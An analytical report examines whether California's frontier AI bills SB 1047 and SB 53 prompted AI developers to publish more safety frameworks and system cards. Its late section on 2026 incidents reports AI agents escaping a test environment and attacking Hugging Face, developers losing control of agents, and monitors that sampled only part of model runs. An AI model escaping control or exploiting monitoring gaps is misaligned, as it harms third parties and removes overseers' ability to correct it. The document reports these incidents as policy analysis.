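That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and publish a safety framework with trade secrets removed. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack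 on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit.

Publishing these documents would have been a small part of the cost. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and then $300 million. Courts could also award damages. The attorney general could seek a court order against a developer before anyone was harmed, which might have delayed a model it had already paid to train.

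Meta had more to lose than some other developers because it lets people download its models, and anyone who downloads one can alter it and remove its safeguards. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that even altered copies did not cause critical harm. In June 2024 a Meta executive complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model.

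### SB 53: publication and incident reports

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and policy experts to recommend rules for the most powerful models. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group reported, and the Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 votes to 0. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, explains that the Assembly added the publication duties later, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support for compulsory disclosure. The experts published their final report on 17 June, and by 12 July business groups were objecting to the bill's deadline for reporting incidents.

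Amendments on 5 September made the bill milder. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they used only internally, but would have to send the state confidential summaries. The Senate accepted the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

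| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety framework and yearly audit report, both redacted | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Safety duties | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
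| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The signed text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts its heavier duties only on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it yearly and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model. They can put the summaries in a *system card*, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that many developers already published with their models. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but smaller ones need only cover basics such as release date, languages and intended uses when they report on a new model.

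Watts and Zimmerman argued that size raised a company's political costs by drawing attention to it. SB 53 bases duties on size, so a developer with $600 million in revenue has heavier duties than one with $400 million, even if neither is well known. If larger developers published more as the bill advanced, visibility would be only one possible reason, and the prospect of heavier duties would be another.

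The penalties are also small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. But a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new framework to comply with the law and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the voluntary policy may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

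### Voluntary commitments as an argument for and against the bills

Opponents of SB 1047 cited the industry's voluntary commitments, much as the political cost hypothesis would predict. The White House had secured these commitments on AI safety from leading developers in July 2023. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce urged Assembly members to vote against the bill and pointed out that many members of its coalition had signed the commitments. It made the same point to Newsom on 6 September when it asked for a veto (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). OpenAI (2024) also cited the commitments in its 21 August letter to Wiener opposing the bill.

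SB 1047 cannot have prompted these promises, since Wiener introduced it more than six months later. The promises were also a secondary argument. OpenAI and the Chamber mainly argued that AI raised national questions and that the federal government was already dealing with them. In its letter, OpenAI listed international agreements, a presidential order and bills in Congress, but left out its own safety framework. If it had published that framework to show legislators that a law was unnecessary, the letter would have been an obvious place to mention it.

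In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) cited OpenAI's framework in support of regulation. It offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. It named the frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer had adopted, and noted that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one. Anthropic argued that a narrower bill would not unduly burden leading developers, since they already had such frameworks. Wiener likewise described SB 1047 as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

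The argument became more prominent with SB 53. One of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." The law contains a finding that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. Voluntary disclosure had made the bill's requirements look like a small added burden. The chance of a law if firms disclose (*q* in the earlier formula) may have been higher than the chance if they stay silent (*p*).

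Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not justify the veto by citing what companies were already doing, and he insisted that developers must adopt safety protocols. Opponents got the veto they wanted, but there is little sign that the companies' voluntary commitments produced it.

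### Why a developer might ask for a law

The political cost hypothesis assumes that firms want to avoid regulation, yet some AI developers asked for it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate AI. Such a general request commits a firm to little, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months later. In its letter, OpenAI instead backed three federal bills, none of which would have imposed safety duties on it. As OpenAI described them, one supported a federal AI safety institute, another gave researchers access to computing resources and the third funded AI education.

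After the August amendments to SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and was the only frontier developer the Assembly committee listed as a registered supporter. The committee listed OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents. The listed opponents were business associations, so a developer could leave the objections to them.

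Anthropic may have meant what it said. In 2024 it told legislators that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it proposed that a developer share liability if flaws in its safety framework led to a catastrophe. That rule would have exposed Anthropic to large claims. A company that expects its safeguards to be better than its competitors' has less to fear from such a rule, but a company trying only to minimise its legal exposure would be unlikely to have suggested it.

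It may also have preferred a mild law to a harsh one. Suppose a developer sees a 30 percent chance of a law that would cost it $200 million, an expected cost of $60 million. It could support a milder bill that would cost it $5 million and, if enacted, reduce the chance of the harsh law to 10 percent. Its expected cost would then be $20 million plus $5 million, a saving of $35 million. Supporting the milder bill would reduce the developer's political costs through lobbying rather than disclosure.

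Anthropic's proposals fit this explanation fairly well. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop the new agency, let companies decide what their frameworks contained and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. SB 53 reflects all three requests, but it omits the liability rule Anthropic had also proposed. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval." SB 53 fines large developers that break their own frameworks, but it still lets them write weak ones. Anthropic therefore endorsed a bill that lacked much of the incentive it had called essential a year earlier.

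New York's legislature had also passed a harsher bill, the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Support for California's bill could have helped establish a milder model for other states or Congress.

The business associations seem not to have wanted even a mild law. When they asked for the veto in 2024, they said they would support a more modest measure the following year, perhaps one that built on federal safety guidance. SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, but the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed it unless legislators made further changes. Their earlier offer may have been sincere, since they had substantive complaints about SB 53, including the risk of exposing trade secrets, but it was easier to make when there was no such bill to vote on.

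Third, a developer may support rules because they cost its rivals more. Fortune reported suspicions that regulation would protect a few large developers from competition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. The suspicion fits SB 53 poorly where start-ups are concerned, because the law exempts them from most of its duties. Anthropic supported that exemption, while the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that small companies can also build dangerous models.

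The suspicion is more plausible for large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework and detailed system cards, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while a large competitor that published less would have to catch up. In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. That argument is consistent with sincerely wanting everyone to disclose and with wanting competitors to bear the same costs.

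In 2025 Anthropic also proposed a federal law that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and prohibit them from lying about following their frameworks or punishing employees who reported violations. SB 53 already imposes much the same duties, so the law would add little to Anthropic's costs, and proposing it does not help show whether the company's support for regulation is sincere or self-interested. The liability rule that Anthropic suggested in 2024 is better evidence of sincerity, because it could have cost the company a great deal. Overall, Anthropic appears to have sincerely supported regulation while also trying to keep its own compliance costs low.

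Anthropic was not trying to avert SB 53. If it published more while the bill was advancing, it may have been showing that the requirements were feasible, which would make the law more likely. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, so they are better cases for testing whether firms disclose more to avert regulation, as the political cost hypothesis predicts.

### When disclosure should have risen and fallen

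The dates of the two bills give different predictions for developers trying to avert a law and for developers preparing for one.

| Period | Status of the bills | Disclosure to avert a law | Disclosure to prepare for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2024 | SB 1047 advances | Rises, mainly among prominent opponents | Rises slowly as passage becomes likelier |
| September 2024 | Newsom considers SB 1047 | Peaks before the veto | Continues, among all developers the bill covers |
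| October 2024 to June 2025 | SB 1047 is dead, and SB 53 has no publication duties yet | Falls or stops growing | New work mostly stops |
| July to September 2025 | SB 53 requires publication | Rises a little | Rises among developers likely to be covered |
| October to December 2025 | SB 53 is law but not in force | No reason to try to avert SB 53 | Peaks, in the form the law requires |

SB 53 makes some disclosures mandatory from January 2026. Developers still choose whether to publish more, such as an account of the risks from models they use only internally.

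Disclosure should have fallen only modestly after the veto. Newsom had promised further action and immediately appointed the expert group, so developers could expect another bill. A developer that had already prepared a safety framework would also have saved little by withdrawing it. If the threat had weakened, developers would more likely have made fewer new commitments or disclosed less detail about new models.

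Neither bill gave developers an ideal reason to disclose voluntarily in the hope of heading it off. SB 1047 threatened large losses, but a published framework could not replace its rules on liability and unsafe releases. SB 53 required little more than disclosure, so voluntary publication was a close substitute, but most large developers would have saved little by defeating the bill. The hypothesis therefore predicts a larger rise in disclosure in 2024, when developers had more to lose, provided they thought disclosure could influence legislators or the governor. A larger rise in late 2025 would suggest that they were preparing to comply with SB 53.

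The September 2025 amendments offer a narrower test because they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue had reason to prepare over the summer but little reason after the change. If it stopped work on its framework in September while larger developers continued, the earlier work was probably preparation for compliance. However, few companies that train models on this scale have revenue between the two thresholds, and a fast-growing one might expect to pass $500 million soon anyway.

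Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a month with many releases will produce many cards whether or not a bill is advancing. To detect a response to the bills, researchers need to compare how much developers disclosed about each model and identify which developers began to publish information they had previously withheld.

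## What AI developers published as the bills advanced

No published study appears to have tested whether California's bills led AI developers to disclose more. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares how developers revised their safety frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect. Other research covers ordinary listed companies that mention AI in their annual reports.

This comparison of developers' publications with the bills' dates is therefore new analysis, not an established finding. It covers seven developers, which faced several other pressures in the same months.

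### The first safety frameworks

If developers were trying to avert SB 1047, we would expect those without a safety framework to have published one between February and September 2024, but only Google DeepMind did.

| Developer | First framework | Where the bills stood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | SB 1047 not yet introduced |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | SB 1047 not yet introduced |
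| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | SB 1047 days from passing the Senate |
| Meta | February 2025 | SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 without publication duties |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The same |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The same |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The same |

SB 1047 cannot explain the first two frameworks. OpenAI (2023) described its work on a framework in October 2023, in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The update reported how the company was keeping the promises it had made to the White House that July. Those promises may have been an attempt to avert federal regulation.

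Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks more than four months after Newsom's veto. Their timing is explained much better by a promise made at a summit in Seoul than by either bill. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including all seven in the table, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. All four published in the eight days ending with the Paris opening. Google DeepMind had published four days before the Seoul summit began. The California Senate passed SB 1047 on the day of the Seoul promise, so it is unclear from the date alone whether the summit or the bill influenced Google DeepMind. Overall, the summits can account for five of the seven frameworks, and SB 1047 can account for one at most.

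Meta's behavior is the hardest to reconcile with the political cost hypothesis. SB 1047 threatened Meta more than it threatened some other developers, and Meta opposed the bill, yet it published no framework while legislators debated it.

Perhaps the Seoul promise was enough to ease political pressure, since a company could point to it immediately and put off writing the framework for almost nine months. That would be a form of pre-emption that took little effort, but it was probably not aimed at California. National governments organised the summits, and the signatories included South Korean, French and Chinese companies that had little reason to worry about a bill in one American state. Keeping the promise after the veto also fits legitimacy theory, since missing a public deadline would have been embarrassing whether or not a bill was pending.

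### Revisions that weakened commitments

A developer can publish a framework and later promise less. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and recorded which commitments each developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added. The comparison covered 710 commitments in twelve revisions. The table shows ten of the revisions, leaving out one by the South Korean company Naver and one by xAI that changed a single commitment. The table's "weakened" column includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document.

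| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
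| Meta, version 2 | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

At first sight, the timing supports the hypothesis. Between the veto and the summer of 2025, when the threat of regulation was weakest, Anthropic and OpenAI weakened 77 (87 percent) of the 89 existing commitments they changed. From July to September 2025, when SB 53 contained publication requirements, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened 34 (67 percent) of the 51 they changed.

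However, each period contains only two of these revisions, and they come from different developers. Anthropic published its revision about two weeks after the veto, so the company had probably drafted most of it before Newsom decided. Competition also played a part, since OpenAI's April 2025 version said the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Weaker commitments don't necessarily mean less disclosure, because a developer can describe lax safeguards in as much detail as strict ones.

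Developers' explanations of these changes bear more directly on disclosure than the changes themselves. Most revisions came with some explanation, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Judged strictly, these explanations failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. One definition had covered AI that substantially accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates".

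This looks like a mild form of greenwash. Zhu does not infer intent to mislead, and suggests that the people who write such explanations may simply be keen on whatever is new. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models helped with the coding and did all the reliability checks, and nobody other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

### System cards that came late or not at all

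Several developers released models in 2025 without publishing a system card at the same time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a card for it in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined the leading model of each of 13 developers. Only four developers had tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four, but Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI were not.

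The Gemini and GPT-4.1 lapses came between the two bills, when a developer trying to avert regulation would have had less reason to disclose. xAI's card appeared while SB 53 was before the Assembly. That order fits the hypothesis, but these releases are well known because critics complained about them. A fair count would include every release in 2024 and 2025, whether its disclosure was on time or late. The complaints may also have prompted the late cards more directly than any bill did.

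### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The index that Wan and colleagues produced covers a longer period. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced it as a yearly score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information a developer discloses, from the data and computing power behind a model to its risks, its users and the rules for using it.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
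| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

A change of method explains much of the rise to 58. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. Developers used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. The timing also suggests a response to SB 1047, because the 2024 edition appeared in May, three months after Wiener introduced the bill.

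The researchers changed the method again in 2025, replacing 55 of the items, altering 36 and keeping nine. They also made several of the tests harder. Seven developers submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers prepared the other six reports themselves, and those developers scored about half as high on average as the seven that submitted their own. The sample changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entering for the first time. Because of these differences, the 17-point fall in the average score is weak evidence of how much any one developer changed.

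Comparing only companies scored in both years avoids the problem of the changing sample. The scores of the five developers in the table fell by an average of 11 points between 2024 and 2025. Among the other four companies, large gains by IBM and Writer roughly offset a large fall by Mistral and a small one by AI21 Labs. If SB 53 had been pushing the best-known developers to disclose more, they should have done better than the others, but they did worse. However, the new items may have been harder for them than for IBM, which discloses a great deal about how it builds its models.

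Another difficulty is that the 2025 edition's scores combine information from two periods. The edition covers models that were current in May, during the quiet months between the bills, but the researchers accepted corrections from companies in August and September, when SB 53 was close to passing.

Most of the index concerns matters that neither bill covered. OpenAI earned no more than three of the 34 points for information about data, computing power and other inputs, but it earned 60 percent of the points for disclosing risks and 80 percent of those for disclosing safeguards. Its overall score could therefore fall while it remained fairly open about safety. It lost one point, for example, because it no longer named its cloud provider, as it had in 2024.

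Competition and lawsuits can explain much of this secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that developers may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on disclosing training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A threat of regulation might increase disclosure about safety while competition reduces disclosure about everything else, and a single score would hide both changes.

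The ranking also differs from the pattern in environmental reporting, where larger companies tend to disclose more. The three highest scores in 2025 went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these major developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Business customers who ask detailed questions before they buy may have more influence on disclosure than legislators.

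### The European code of practice

The European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models in July 2025, the same month that publication duties were added to SB 53. Developers can sign the code to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. The act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025, with penalties for breaking them starting a year later.

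A developer that improved its framework in the second half of 2025 could therefore have been responding to regulation in the EU, in California or both. The content of the revisions sometimes helps show which. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment or AI's ability to copy itself. Google added one on harmful manipulation. The European code lists manipulation as a systemic risk, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it, so the code is the better explanation for that section.

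Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, thought it had come too late to affect the amount of disclosure measured by their 2025 scores, but they thought it had influenced the content.

In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) itself linked the two sets of rules. It said that it intended to sign the code, which already contained requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California", and asked the state to avoid duplicating them. A document that OpenAI wrote to comply with the code in Europe could therefore also support its case for a milder law in California. Asking what OpenAI would have published without SB 53 does not separate these two purposes, because the company might have signed the code anyway and cited it in California only because it had the opportunity.

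Meta was the only one of the five developers in the index table that had not signed the code by the end of 2025. Its 2026 safety framework revision added 57 commitments, more than twice as many as any other revision in Zhu's study. If the code were the main influence on these frameworks, Meta's should have changed less than the signatories' did. SB 53 is a plausible reason for the additions, since Meta had to comply with it from January. The EU's AI Act is another, because it binds Meta whether or not the company signs the code.

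### Frameworks and system cards under SB 53

Some developers visibly prepared for SB 53 in the weeks before it took effect. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the deadline. xAI revised its framework the same month. Among the pre-2026 revisions in Zhu's study, this was the only one that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Newsom had already signed the law, so neither document could have prevented it.

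Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework to comply with SB 53. According to the National Law Review, the law also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Publishing a system card late, as happened in 2025, could now be a violation.

The law requires developers to cover more topics than some voluntary frameworks did. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, how it takes account of national and international standards, and how it ensures internally that staff follow the framework. Anthropic's compliance document also covers the theft of models, responses to safety incidents, and the risk that an AI system might sabotage its developers or escape their control. Anthropic says much of this extends what it was already doing.

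The change at OpenAI was larger. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document covering the legal requirements of both SB 53 and the European code. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework did not include an assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The new document appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect but about two months before European penalties began, so the European deadline may have influenced its timing more.

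Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, alongside the legal document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Keeping two documents lets a developer promise more than the law requires without making every promise a legal duty. It also lets a developer loosen the voluntary policy without changing the legal one. In 2026 Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments in its voluntary policy and strengthened four. It explained at length why it was loosening promises that had not depended on what competitors did, but it did not mention that its commitments on security audits had moved to the compliance framework.

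SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require a list of the changes. Zhu found that explanations did not identify 60 percent of material changes in the revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the later ones. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only three earlier revisions and five later ones, but there is no sign of improvement. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a list of changes, but the company has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

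The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In its new framework, OpenAI had promised to assign each model a tier from one to three for each of the four kinds of risk. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no such tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its system cards. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks "critical", the highest level.

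No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusation. If it is correct, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for three violations. The case also shows why disclosure under the law is hard to count. OpenAI published a new framework and a card for every model, so a simple tally would show more disclosure, even though the cards lacked an assessment that OpenAI had promised in the framework.

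### Incidents and disclosure beyond the legal minimum

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the escape the same month. Other incidents became public over the summer and autumn, some involving Anthropic's models.

Much of this disclosure seems to have been voluntary. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reviews incidents that developers published and finds that nearly all of them appear to fall outside SB 53's duty to report, though it leaves the legal question open. For deceptive behaviour, the duty applies only if the behaviour clearly increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The law also requires developers to report incidents to the state, not to the public. Before it took effect, only three of 13 developers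 regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), so those that published details in 2026 were doing more than most had done before.

Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. Publishing the bad news was probably its best choice, as in the earlier example of a firm facing a likely leak. The disclosure therefore need not have been an attempt to avert regulation.

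The incidents soon raised political costs. Advocacy groups sued five developers in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same month and accused the company of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. CBS News had reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents.

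Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are true, OpenAI acted similarly to the chemical companies after Bhopal, which chose what information to volunteer and resisted demands for the rest. Developers may also not know how many incidents have occurred. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

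OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is a clearer example of disclosure beyond the legal minimum. The company revealed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also described new controls, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such an account.

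The hypothesis predicts such disclosure when a company faces large political costs, and OpenAI did by November. But OpenAI could have published the same document because of the incidents, without any political threat. Customers and employees wanted to know what had gone wrong, and OpenAI had real changes to describe. In August, months before the lawsuits, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its test environments and rewriting its safety rules.

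OpenAI's public position is also ambiguous. In a statement on AI policy, it promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support". An industry trying to show that laws were unnecessary might say the same. But OpenAI also said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September. It may have wanted a federal law milder than the alternatives, or it may have concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. What it published about its own controls is consistent with both explanations.

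### A test that could settle more

A better test would score each system card and framework on a fixed checklist. Half of the items should be information that the bills demanded, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and half should be information that neither bill demanded, such as energy use or the sources of training data. If a developer became more open for general reasons, its scores on both halves should rise together, but if it was responding to the bills, the rise should be mainly in the first half.

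Suppose that while SB 1047 advanced, OpenAI's cards added three items that were in the bill and one that was not, a difference of two. Suppose also that the cards of a developer too small to be covered by the bill added one of each, a difference of zero. The estimated effect of the bill would then be two items. This triple-difference calculation is like Hsueh's for the Clean Power Plan, but it compares kinds of information instead of companies with and without climate managers.

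Researchers should score the documents' content rather than their length, because companies can write more about AI without revealing much more. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that British companies' annual reports mentioned AI risks increasingly often, but the quality of those disclosures did not keep up. In American filings, *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that companies' reports of actually using AI tripled per filing but shrank as a share of everything they wrote about AI. Human coders should do at least part of the scoring without knowing the documents' publication dates, so that their expectations about the bills do not affect the scores.

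The choice of dates matters as much as the scoring. February and August 2025 are poor choices because the Paris summit and the European rules fell in those months. The September 2024 veto is better because developers could not be sure of it in advance, and some released similar models before and after it. OpenAI, for example, released o1-preview 17 days before the veto and the full o1 model in December, each with a system card. Counting the cards would show no change, but comparing their contents might. The SB 53 amendments of July and September 2025 offer two more dates. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Those bills could provide further tests, although a developer that already complies with California's law may have little more to disclose.

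The comparison between developers is harder to fix, because there are only seven of them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, so the hypothesis predicts that their disclosure grew most. Even the most favourable ranking, with the two in first and second place, would barely meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. There are 21 ways to choose two developers from seven, so that ranking would occur by chance one time in 21, or 4.8 percent of the time. If the two ranked first and third, the probability of a result at least that favourable would be two in 21, or 9.5 percent, which is not significant.

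Scoring hundreds of system cards would not solve this problem, since one developer's cards tend to follow the same policies and their scores tend to rise or fall together. Adding more developers would help. Among all twelve that have published safety frameworks, two given developers would rank first and second by chance 1.5 percent of the time, and first and third or better 3 percent of the time. However, the added companies are mostly smaller, and some are based abroad, so their disclosure might have changed differently even without the bills.

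Even with a clear result, the motive would remain uncertain, because a developer preparing for SB 1047 would have added many of the same items as one hoping to defeat it. Internal documents could help distinguish the two. Discussions of a safety framework between a developer's staff and its lobbyists before a vote would suggest pre-emption, while drafts from its compliance lawyers would suggest preparation. Lawsuits like those of November 2026 may eventually make some of these documents public.
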